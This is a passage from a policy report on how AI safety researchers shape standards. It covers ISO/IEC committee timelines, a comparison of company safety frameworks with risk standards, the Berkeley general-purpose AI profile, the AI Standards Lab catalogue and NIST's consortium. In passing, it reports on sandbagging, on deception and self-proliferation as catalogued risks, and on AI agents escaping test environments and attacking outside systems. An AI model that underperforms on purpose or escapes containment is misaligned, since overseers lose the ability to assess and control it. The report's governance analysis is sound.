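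Earlier preliminary items give some idea of the pace. Records from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee, show that SC 42 approved a preliminary item on the data life cycle in spring 2021 and agreed to ballot a full project that October. An item on ethical and societal concerns took about a year, from April 2022 to April 2023. Both items led to a ballot, but they may give too favourable an impression because items that lapse are harder to find in such records. At a similar pace, the safety item would lead to a proposal between late 2026 and mid-2027. Development usually takes another 18 to 36 months, so the standard would be published between about 2028 and 2030.

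### How company frameworks compare with risk standards

A future safety standard could draw on developers' own frontier safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) examines what frameworks and standards could each adopt from the other. Its 23 authors include Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab and people from MLCommons and the Standards Council of Canada.

The paper compares five companies' 2025 frameworks with ISO 31000 and with ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. The frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, were chosen because they were among the most established. The paper also draws on Guide 51 and ISO 14971. The comparison follows the usual stages of risk management and ends with 21 recommendations for future standards.

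| Stage | Stronger in the company frameworks | Stronger in the standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation | Incident reporting and outside testing | Adequate resources and continual improvement |
| Criteria | Thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities | Criteria based on consequences and likelihood |
| Identifying risks | A concrete list of catastrophic risks | A systematic search, including the limits of what is known |
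| Analysis | Early warning signs that trigger deeper tests | Several methods, leading to an estimate of the risk |
| Decision | Set options, such as Meta's "do not release" | Records of how the organisation reached the decision |
| Safeguards | Measures specific to AI, such as staged release | A justified plan and a check on the remaining risk |

The main weakness Ziosi and colleagues found is that the frameworks do not link capability to risk. A framework may classify a model as past a threshold for cyberattacks without estimating how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Most of the frameworks do not define risk. OpenAI's refers to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. It is also unclear whether a "high" level in one field is as dangerous as a "high" level in another.

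The standards usually begin with a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Ziosi and colleagues suggest starting with the developer's internal use of the model, where the setting is well defined, and monitoring what customers do after release. The standards also lack a shared definition of risk, since Guide 51 and ISO 14971 define it in terms of harm and ISO 31000 defines it in terms of objectives.

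The comparison is a qualitative reading of published documents, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they disclose. Some of the contrast is to be expected because a framework is one company's policy, while a general standard has to suit organisations of every kind. The findings apply only to the 2025 versions of the frameworks.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers state which risks they consider in scope, and suggest possible criteria, including whether a risk is measurable and whether it is immediate. OpenAI's framework already requires a risk to be measurable. Such criteria could exclude a slow loss of human control over AI systems, which might be neither measurable nor immediate but still be catastrophic.

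### Turning a capability threshold into a risk criterion

Ziosi and colleagues want thresholds to refer to severity and likelihood, with reasons given for the choice. They don't provide a worked example, so the one below is invented, including its wording and all its numbers.

A developer's framework says that stronger safeguards apply once a model "can substantially help a small group attack a power grid". Testers can check for that ability, but the sentence does not say how good the safeguards have to be. To turn it into a risk criterion, the developer adds the following:

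1. **Context:** the model is available to the public for a year, and the developer monitors its use.
2. **Severity:** the criterion counts attacks that cut off power to at least a million people for a week.
3. **Risk:** the developer estimates how many such attacks the model would add each year, compared with a world without it.
4. **Limit:** the model may add at most 0.0001 attacks a year, or one every 10,000 years, and the developer publishes its reasons for choosing this figure.
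5. **Decision:** if the estimate is above the limit, the developer improves the safeguards and estimates again, or withholds the model.

A simple formula gives the estimate:

Added attacks per year = N × (1 − b) × (s₁ − s₀)

Here N is the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, s₀ is their chance of success without the model, s₁ is their chance with its full help, and b is the share of groups that the safeguards prevent from getting useful help. The formula assumes that the model does not lead more groups to attempt an attack.

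Suppose 20 groups try each year, and the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Without safeguards, the model adds 20 × 0.004 = 0.08 attacks a year, or one every 12.5 years. The last column of the table shows the result if the model actually raises the chance to 2 percent.

| Groups blocked | Added attacks a year if s₁ is 0.5% | Added attacks a year if s₁ is 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
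| None | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 0.0008 | 0.0038 |
| 99.875% | 0.0001 (meets the limit) | 0.000475 |
| 99.98% | 0.000016 (meets the limit) | 0.000076 (meets the limit) |

Safeguards that stop 99 percent of groups miss the limit by a factor of eight, even on the more favourable estimate. This shortfall would not have been apparent from the original threshold.

Proving that the safeguards are good enough is harder. To be 95 percent confident that they block at least 99.875 percent of groups, testers would need about 2,400 independent simulated attacks without a failure. Each would have to be a full campaign, with as many prompts as a determined group would try. Fifty campaigns without a failure would show, with the same confidence, only that the safeguards block at least about 94 percent of groups. Under the proposal for TS 42119-8, the specification would set no minimum number of tests, so someone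 else would have to decide how many are enough.

Aviation has a mature criterion, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, that limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous operation. Aircraft engineers can use long service records to estimate how often parts fail. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks on power grids, so the 20 groups and the 0.5 percent would be guesses, and a developer could choose guesses that favour release.

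The numbers are still useful because an outside expert can challenge them one by one. A standard could require the developer to have them reviewed independently and to use a cautious estimate (the last column in this example). Ziosi and colleagues also allow qualitative criteria, as long as the developer explains the choice. Using such criteria may be more honest where the guesses vary by a factor of a thousand.

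### Whether the recommendations have reached a draft

There is no public evidence that any of the 21 recommendations has reached a draft standard. The TS 42119-8 project began four weeks before Ziosi and colleagues published their comparison on 9 October 2025, and its working draft is not public. The proposal already included a plan to combine several testing methods, which is also one of their recommendations, so finding that idea in the final text would not show that they influenced it. The European risk management draft's rule on setting criteria in advance is not evidence of their influence either, because it comes from ISO 14971.

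The preliminary item on safety is a more likely route, since Gealy leads it and SC 42 has not yet decided its content. If it becomes a formal proposal, national bodies may publish the scope for comment, as BSI did for TS 42119-8. Outsiders could then check whether the scope includes defining risk and having developers link capability thresholds to the severity and likelihood of harm.

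## Writing profiles and source documents outside the committees

Ziosi and colleagues recommended what future standards should contain. Some safety researchers write the clauses themselves, publishing complete guidance that a committee, agency or company can copy. They can do this without a committee seat or the support of a national standards body. Two examples are a series of documents from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and a catalogue from the AI Standards Lab.

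### Text drafted for NIST

While writing its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST was open to covering catastrophic risks but wanted advice that developers could act on. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write such advice in depth, so they drafted it themselves in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022).

Their text covers unintended uses and misuses, catastrophic risks, human rights, and the reporting of risks and incidents. They took their scale for rating how bad a harm would be from an older NIST publication and changed very little. They expanded "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. NIST staff would have recognised most of the scale, and could have dropped the list without rewriting the rest.

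Barrett and colleagues proposed text for the framework's first version only if it met several criteria. Companies had to be able to use it at a reasonable cost and to measure, or at least document, what they had done. It had to fit their existing risk management, the ISO/IEC drafts and the draft AI Act. Each piece also had to be small and separable, so that NIST could reject one and keep the others.

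The researchers put several topics close to AI safety research on a list of ideas for later, including how to measure whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals, and whether a system could improve itself. Committee members often make such compromises, but the researchers made this one before NIST had objected to anything.

They also advised NIST to produce a separate profile for general-purpose AI. The Berkeley group then wrote one itself.

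### The Berkeley profile

The group published the first version in November 2023 and followed it with Version 1.1, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). CITRIS, a University of California institute that took part, calls Version 1.1 the "first annual update" in its article *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, but a second update does not appear to have followed. In February 2026 the group published a separate 67-page profile on AI agents, a topic that Version 1.1 had left for later.

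Version 1.1 is partly out of date. Its examples of frontier models date from August 2024, and it describes duties under a US executive order that the government withdrew in the month the profile came out. It also predates the final GPAI Code of Practice. Formal standards go out of date too, but their committees have to review them on a schedule, while a university group needs new funding and a reason to keep updating its profile.

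The profile follows the four functions of NIST's framework.

| Function | Subject | Example from the profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Policies, roles and responsibilities | Take on the risk management tasks that your organisation is best placed to do |
| Map | Identifying risks in context | Identify foreseeable misuse, such as help with biological weapons |
| Measure | Assessing how trustworthy the system is | Red-team the model, and track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet |
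| Manage | Deciding how to respond to risks | Use controls such as independent audits and gradual increases in model size |

NIST divides each function into numbered tasks. Barrett and colleagues keep the numbers and add advice and resources for developers of general-purpose models, so a company that already uses the framework can fit the new material into its existing process. A separate document matches the guidance to ISO/IEC 23894, the AI Act and other rules. But if NIST made a major revision, the Berkeley group would have to revise its guidance too.

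The profile also applies to research models that never leave the developer's premises. These models are outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, and Cihon expected the market to neglect them.

### Three of the nine priority steps

Barrett and colleagues list nine high-priority steps as the minimum for anyone using the profile. One is to set risk thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. They quote NIST's framework, under which a developer should safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until it can manage those risks sufficiently. They also include more specific tasks from NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI. The developer should:

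- define tiers of risk, and minimum thresholds for approving deployment
- ask the communities concerned which uses are unacceptable
- plan regular evaluations of dangerous capabilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- keep an up-to-date ranking of identified and expected risks
- prepare a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable

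A second priority step is to revisit all of this at each go/no-go decision, including decisions on major investments. A company following the profile would therefore check its thresholds before paying for a large training run as well as before release. An auditor could ask for the thresholds, the evaluation plan and the plan to halt. But NIST's sentence does not define when a developer has managed a risk "sufficiently", so the company would still have to judge that itself.

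A third priority step is to use controls that reduce risk throughout the model's life. The profile includes a detailed rule for developers who want to let people download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Once people have the weights, the developer cannot shut down the systems they build with them. It should therefore proceed in this order:

1. Offer the model with closed or restricted access.
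2. Wait for a sufficient period, and continue only if no substantial risks or harms emerge.
3. Establish enough confidence in its risk management, including for safety and misuse.
4. Release the weights.

In the introduction to their profile, Barrett and colleagues write that the largest and most capable models should get the longest and deepest evaluation before release. They acknowledge that it would be especially difficult to reach enough confidence for these models. The introduction gives no minimum waiting period, so a company that waited two weeks and one that waited a year could both claim to have followed the rule.

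The guidance recommends these steps. A committee would have to change "should" to "shall" to make any of them a requirement, and would probably have to define "sufficient".

### Tests on released models

The Berkeley group tested Version 1.0 on four already-released models: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little information (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*). The group repeated the exercise on newer models for Version 1.1 and published the results as a separate document.

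The outside testers used only public information, so the ratings partly measure disclosure. A company with careful internal procedures but few publications could be rated poorly. The exercise shows that outsiders can apply the steps to real models, which is useful to a regulator or journalist. It does not show whether a development team could follow the profile at reasonable cost, or whether doing so would make a model safer. A trial inside a company during development would help answer the first question, but no developer appears to have published one.

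### The AI Standards Lab's catalogue

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is written for people who draft standards and codes. Its six authors, all working as part of the AI Standards Lab, surveyed published research and turned it into short entries, each describing either a source of risk or a measure that can reduce risk. The entries read much like those in a dictionary or introductory textbook. The authors used their own wording to avoid other people's copyright, and mostly left out measures already covered by ISO/IEC 42001 and three related standards.

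The catalogue is about 43 pages long, and its seven chapters range from model development to effects on society. One chapter covers agency, including deception, self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Gipiškis and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or that all the risks are equally important. They suggest using it as a checklist so that a safety team is less likely to overlook something.

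The entries deliberately contain no instructions. One explains that developers can document how they collect, label and maintain training data, and how people might unintentionally misuse it, but it does not specify when developers should do so. The catalogue therefore saves a committee research but does less to shorten negotiation, because the committee would still have to decide which providers need the documentation and how much is enough, and members are likely to argue about both.

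Some measures are labelled "experimental", and a company could decline to use them because they may fall outside the state of the art as the Commission defines it. But Gipiškis and colleagues argue that knowledge of the listed risk sources is already part of the state of the art. If a committee agreed, a company could not ignore a risk such as deception just because the measures against it were immature.

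The catalogue is less useful for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues call this arguably the most difficult step because it combines moral and technical judgement, and they argue that under the AI Act a company should not make the moral judgement alone. They consider further discussion outside the scope of their paper.

The paper is under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit (CC BY 4.0), except for the catalogue and one explanatory section, which are in the public domain (CC0). Anyone can copy or change those parts without attribution. By contrast, most of Barrett and colleagues' 2022 paper is under CC BY, so a committee that copied its wording would have to credit it. Many standards bodies do not disclose who helped write a text, so public-domain material suits them better. The drawback for the Lab is that a committee could use whole paragraphs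 without any record of where they came from.

### Evidence that anyone has used them

The 2022 paper was meant for NIST, but NIST does not seem to have adopted much of its detail. Barrett and colleagues had mainly hoped that NIST would include detailed guidance on catastrophic risks in the first version of the framework, which was published in January 2023. In a revision dated February 2023, they wrote that NIST had so far treated these risks more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for such guidance.

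The revision also contains a note for readers "referred to this document as an informative reference" for two of the framework's tasks, on identifying and rating impacts. This suggests that official guidance referred readers to the paper, or that its authors expected it to. A listing by NIST itself would be stronger evidence.

The framework's sentence about stopping work when catastrophic risks are present may not have come from the Berkeley group. NIST had already mentioned catastrophic risks to society, and the need to align advanced AI, in a 2021 concept paper. The researchers had also sent NIST comments before they wrote their guidance, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

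When NIST was preparing its guidance on generative AI, UC Berkeley offered Version 1.0 of the profile as a resource. NIST may or may not have used it, but Version 1.1 does reproduce actions from NIST's own profile, published in July 2024.

The profile on AI agents has attracted some attention. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) lists it as a reference, and Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* advertised its launch event. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) summarises it, including the profile's six levels of autonomy and its call for emergency shutdown at the top two. The article repeatedly uses the word "mandates", although the profile cannot mandate anything. This coverage is not evidence that any developer has changed its practice.

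No AI company appears to have said publicly that it follows the Berkeley profile or the Lab's catalogue, and no published standard appears to credit the catalogue. Similar wording in a company's policy would not prove influence, because Barrett and colleagues based part of their guidance on what OpenAI, DeepMind and Hugging Face were already doing, and AI developers commented on the drafts.

### Compared with a committee seat

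| | Outside document | Committee seat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 13 and 17 months for two Berkeley profiles | 18 to 36 months for an ISO standard, plus time to learn the process |
| Control of wording | Complete, until someone adapts the text | Shared with everyone whose agreement the text needs |
| Transparency | Anyone can read the text and see who wrote it | Drafts are mostly confidential, and individual contributions are hard to trace |
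| Authority | None of its own | The standard may gain force through law, contracts or certification |

The first speed figure covers the time from January 2025, when the Berkeley group named agents as a future topic, to the publication of the agentic profile. The second, seventeen months, covers the time from the group's 2022 recommendation of a general-purpose profile to the release of Version 1.0. That is not much faster than a quick ISO standard, and a committee that adopts the text still has to follow its own procedure.

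Control of the wording is a larger advantage. Version 1.1 has new material on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the Berkeley group could add it without winning a vote. The group's rule on releasing weights might not have survived in a committee that included companies with open models. But debating the rule there would have shown what those companies were willing to accept, which publishing it alone does not.

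An outside document is also easier for a funder to assess, because the funder can read what the grant produced. In a 2022 reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon urged people involved in standards to publish their specifications, partly so that researchers could measure whether the work had any effect.

The main weakness of a profile written outside the committees is its lack of authority. Barrett and colleagues argued that courts and insurers may expect developers to make reasonable use of NIST guidance. Courts and insurers have much less reason to expect developers to use a university document, even one with "standards" in its title. The Berkeley group did not think the profile was enough by itself, and in 2023 Barrett and colleagues called for mandatory standards and for regulators with the power and money to enforce them.

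Outside writing and committee work can support each other, since a committee member can file a passage from an outside document as a comment. A nonprofit without a seat should look for such a member before it starts writing and ask what form of text that member could use. A committee with an open draft may find two pages of replacement clauses more useful than a full profile.

### Recognising an unused document early

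Some documents are likely to go unused from the start, because their writers cannot name a particular draft that needs the text or anyone able to add it. The 2022 paper had such a draft, since NIST was writing the framework and had described what it lacked. The later Berkeley profile was less clearly meant for a particular draft. It was mainly for developers, but also for evaluators and regulators, and none of them needed it by a set date.

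Once their document is published, writers can check whether it was used by searching the intended user's next public draft for citations to it and for its definitions and distinctive phrases. They should list in advance which passages are original, because a match on wording that came from NIST or ISO is not evidence of use. For the 2022 paper, published in June, this check became possible about two months later, when NIST published the second draft of its framework. For the AI Standards Lab's catalogue, one such check became possible after about 19 months, when prEN 18228 went to enquiry. Anyone who buys that draft can compare the two texts.

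There may be encouraging signs before then, such as an editor asking to adapt a passage or a company trying one of the steps. Downloads, academic citations and a well-attended launch are much weaker signs, because a document can have all of them without changing a standard.

If the first relevant draft contains nothing recognisable from their document and nobody involved in the draft has contacted them, the authors should probably not start a second edition. They could instead pick the few passages that still fit the draft and ask a national committee to submit them. A funder can plan for this by paying for the first version and funding updates only if a named user wants them.

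## NIST and its AI safety consortium as a channel

The Berkeley researchers could draft text for NIST because the agency asks for outside help with most of what it writes on AI. Contributors do not need the backing of a national standards body, and safety groups have used this channel since at least 2019, when they made a joint submission. But the channel has been less stable than the international committees, because NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and follows the priorities of the sitting president.

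### Five ways to reach NIST

| Route | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | NIST publishes questions before it starts drafting, and anyone can answer | Questions about securing AI agents, January 2026 |
| Comments on a draft | Anyone can send criticism or replacement text by a deadline | Two drafts on the misuse of powerful models, 2024 and 2025 |
| Workshop | NIST gathers specialists and writes up what it learned | A May 2026 workshop on AI incidents |
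| The NIST consortium | An organisation signs an agreement and names the staff who will take part | Feedback on incident guidance, October 2026 |
| Zero draft | NIST turns outside suggestions into a draft for a standards body | A July 2026 draft on AI documentation |

Workshops have often led to published text. CAISI held three in 2025 on how to monitor AI systems after release, and NIST (2026) combined the results with a literature review in its report AI 800-4. A May 2026 workshop drew more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. According to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST plans to update its main guidelines on responding to cyber incidents as a result. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) describes a smaller meeting in September 2024, where one recommendation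 was to develop safety benchmarks and testing protocols that work across countries.

Commenting takes little effort, but it is hard to find out what happened to a comment. Unlike an ISO/IEC committee, NIST does not have to respond to each comment, so a group that wants to know whether its advice was useful has to compare the texts itself.

### What safety groups asked for and what NIST published

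NIST began work on its AI Risk Management Framework with a request for information in July 2021. It then held three workshops and published two drafts before finishing the framework in January 2023. The framework lists safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as security, privacy, and fairness. NIST left out most of the detailed guidance on catastrophic risks that Barrett and colleagues had drafted.

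A presidential order of October 2023 then gave NIST several new tasks, including writing a generative AI profile of the framework. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, answered NIST's request for information in February 2024. Several of its recommendations concerned dual-use foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that could also contribute to serious harm. IAPS (2024) recommended that developers of these models keep incident response plans, with thresholds for using them. It also asked that outside evaluators have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine a model properly, and that guidelines specify the desired outcome of an evaluation but not the technical method.

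The final profile, published in July 2024, covers twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends that developers write and update incident response plans, which is close to what IAPS requested. But NIST was already interested in the topic when IAPS wrote, since incident disclosure was one of the four subjects of the public working group on generative AI that NIST had set up in 2023.

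The profile is a weaker match on outside evaluators. It recommends both internal and external evaluation, and it recommends that the people running certain feedback exercises have no direct part in developing the same model. It does not specify how much access or money an outside evaluator needs.

The third document was NIST AI 800-1, which the US AI Safety Institute wrote. The first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came out in July. It recommends that a developer anticipate how people could misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from theft, and measure the risk before release. It also recommends that the developer watch for misuse after release and be open about what it finds.

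The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) sent comments on this draft, as it had on the generative AI profile and on NIST's assignments under the presidential order. NIST published a second draft in January 2025, with a new section on managing misuse risk across the AI supply chain, where several companies may train, host, adapt and sell the same model. The section on key challenges, which had dealt with "mapping and measuring" misuse risks, now deals with managing them. Any of the commenters could have prompted these changes.

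Of the three documents, this one is the closest to the main concerns of safety groups, and it is the only one that NIST does not appear to have published in final form. NIST released the second draft in the last days of the Biden administration, and President Trump revoked the order behind it on his first day in office.

| Request | What NIST published | How close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed guidance on catastrophic risks (Barrett and colleagues, 2022) | A sentence on stopping work until the developer can manage such risks | Weak |
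| Incident response plans for dual-use models (IAPS, 2024) | A recommendation to keep such plans, for generative AI in general | Close, but NIST was already working on incidents |
| Access, independence and resources for outside evaluators (IAPS, 2024) | External evaluation, and some separation between testers and developers | Partial |

### Zero drafts

NIST guidance reaches formal standards only if a committee chooses to use it. The zero drafts pilot tries to make that more likely by writing text specifically for a committee. Dunietz, who leads the project at NIST, explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that it exists because some topics need standards as soon as possible and because the standards process needs expertise from a much wider range of people.

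NIST chose the first two topics, testing and documentation, based on public feedback. In July 2025 it published an outline of the testing draft. According to NIST (2025), submissions on the outline become part of the public record, so outsiders can later compare them with the finished text. This makes zero drafts easier to assess than JTC 21's confidential work.

The documentation draft is further along. In July 2026 NIST published a full text with guidance and templates for what developers tell the public about their models and datasets. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and says the next revision may be the final one. It then plans to submit the text to a standards body, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

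NIST started the pilot to speed up standardisation, but it took 16 months to produce its first public draft, almost as long as a quick ISO standard takes from start to finish. No committee appears to have adopted the NIST text yet. Whether the pilot saves any time depends on how much of the draft a committee wants to renegotiate.

Documentation is relevant to catastrophic risk. If a widely used template had a space for the results of dangerous-capability tests, a developer that left it blank could expect to be asked why. A safety group could propose that addition to NIST in a single email, whereas at JTC 21 it would first have to persuade a national committee or an organisation with liaison status.

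### The consortium in 2024

NIST invited organisations to apply to its consortium between 2 November 2023 and 15 January 2024. It received over 600 letters of interest and had signed up more than 200 members by the time the consortium launched on 8 February 2024. The consortium was to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI to support the new US AI Safety Institute.

At least eight of the founding members in the list that NIST (2024) published were safety nonprofits:

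- METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own
- Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models
- Redwood Research and FAR AI, which do technical safety research
- the Center for AI Safety
- GovAI
- SaferAI, which employs James Gealy
- SecureBio, which works on preventing catastrophic pandemics

That is less than 4 percent of the membership. Several university groups with an interest in advanced AI also joined, including Georgetown's CSET and three groups at Stanford. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft were founding members, as were Visa, the New York Public Library and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. IAPS and the Future of Life Institute were not on the list. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* called the Future of Life Institute's absence an interesting omission. NIST kept adding members after the launch.

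Each consortium member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with NIST. Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, services and facilities to such an agreement but cannot pay the outside partner, so a nonprofit has to fund its own work. In return, it gets regular contact with NIST's scientists and with the companies whose models it wants to examine.

The consortium worked in five areas in 2024: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. Members met in person for the first time that December, by which point there were more than 290. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) describes three results that members presented:

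- findings about a voluntary template with which organisations could report how they apply the generative AI profile
- ways to improve tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering the model's abilities, the likely threats and the test methods
- an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service

The second and third results are directly relevant to catastrophic risk. But NIST describes each in a single sentence and names no contributors, so readers can't tell what METR or SecureBio added.

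NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency never publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The notice about the December meeting makes that claim slightly too strong, but it is a sparse record of a year's work by almost 300 organisations.

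### New names and new instructions

Some of the resistance to safety researchers came from inside NIST, before the change of government. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano is an alignment researcher who founded the organisation from which METR grew. The objectors feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe, would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. The Commerce Department made him the institute's head of AI safety a month later.

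A researcher can have more influence by working at the agency than by submitting any number of comments. Peter Cihon, who apparently wrote the 2019 report urging researchers to join committees, was working for CAISI by 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) set out the problem for participants at the May workshop. The dispute over Christiano suggests that this kind of influence can damage NIST's standing with industry, which depends on looking neutral.

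In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of consortium members in a new version of their agreement, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the announcement, in which the department complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security.

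| Date | Name of the institute | Name of the consortium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Unchanged |
| May 2026 | Unchanged | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
| By November 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Unchanged on most NIST pages |

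The last change follows an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The term usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the government now uses it for AI in general. Anyone searching for NIST's recent work needs to use both terms.

The consortium's stated purpose has also changed. In 2024 NIST described its work as "laying the foundation for AI safety across the world". A later version of the same page refers to "global AI metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement). When NIST announced the new name in May 2026, it said the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI technology.

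### Whether the consortium still meets

NIST set up six task groups in May 2026. They cover:

- a zero draft on testing
- annotation methods for NIST's programme on assessing AI risks and impacts
- open questions in the science of evaluation
- the flaws of large language models, together with the intelligence community's research agency
- documentation templates
- chemical and biological security

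The last is a group from the old consortium that NIST was restarting, so it had evidently paused. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST said it expected the consortium's work to "resume in earnest in August 2026".

At least one more group, Task Group 8, now exists or soon will. It deals with the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, its members gave feedback on guidance about incidents involving AI agents, which NIST and two security agencies issued in October 2026. Their feedback is the best public evidence that the consortium is active again. However, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a November NIST report in which Task Group 8 is still only planned. The report also lists guidance on unintended actions by agents as future work, which suggests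 that NIST wrote at least part of it before October.

So the consortium probably does still meet, at least in task groups. NIST does not appear to have announced another plenary since December 2024.

NIST has published no current list of the consortium's members. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, and NIST has not said which of them did. The February 2024 list therefore cannot show that METR, Apollo Research or SaferAI is still a member, so a funder would need to ask them.

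New organisations, including those based outside the United States, can apply at any time, and NIST expects to review applications about twice a year. Individuals cannot join on their own. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, NIST alone decides who can join any separate groups doing national security research. This could keep outsiders away from some of the most relevant work.

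The amended agreement allows members to describe their role only in a fixed three-sentence statement, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI and does not mention safety. They can also repost NIST's own announcements. NIST asks members to submit drafts of op-eds and similar pieces for review and clearance before publication. This presumably applies only to pieces about the consortium, but the instruction does not say so. A nonprofit that regularly criticises AI policy should get this clarified in writing before it signs.

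A member must also name everyone who contributes, including people who only help behind the scenes. New staff must wait until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them. A small organisation therefore cannot bring in an outside biologist for a week to check a test protocol.

### CAISI's standards and testing work in 2026

NIST's technical work suggests that it is still addressing the dangers of advanced AI, though the names and mission statements alone might give the opposite impression. CAISI made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI has also assessed open-weight Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked on a joint project with the UK's AI Security Institute.

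Some of this work could feed into evaluation standards. Another report, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results, according to a NIST summary. That would help determine how many tests are enough to support a claim about safety, which the international specification for testing language models leaves open.

CAISI also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, the same month the Berkeley group published its profile on agents. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. Companies need to identify agents to know which one carried out an action and on whose authority. NIST's main aims are for people to adopt agents with confidence and for agents to act securely on their users' behalf. Secure agents would be harder for criminals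 to hijack, but the aims do not mention agents escaping their own developers' control.

The October 2026 guidance covers that case. It lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation in which an agent acts without instruction and undermines its operator's rules or safeguards. The practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. For example, if an agent in a test finds a way onto the internet, the developer should notice the unexpected activity, shut the agent down, confirm that it is contained before letting it resume work, and notify the government.

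This guidance is much closer to what IAPS requested in February 2024 than the generative AI profile was. But it arrived 32 months later, after agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. Those incidents probably did more to produce the guidance than any letter from a think tank. Earlier requests may still have given staff some ideas to draw on when the subject became urgent.

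The subject has also worried safety researchers for years, and the institute issued the guidance after "safety" was removed from its name. This is the best evidence for the view that the technical work survived the change of administration. People who hold that view can reasonably say that the old name mattered less than the staff, the laboratory agreements and the demand for good tests.

This channel has limits. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Nobody can easily demonstrate a gradual loss of human control before it happens. The same page gives the institute the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, and of ensuring US dominance in international standards. A nonprofit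 that supports strict rules under the EU's AI Act could end up giving technical help to an institute that lobbies against them.

Outsiders have a smaller part in some of CAISI's work than they might have hoped for in 2024. CAISI negotiates its testing agreements directly with companies, and its own staff lead the evaluations.

### Working with a channel that depends on one administration

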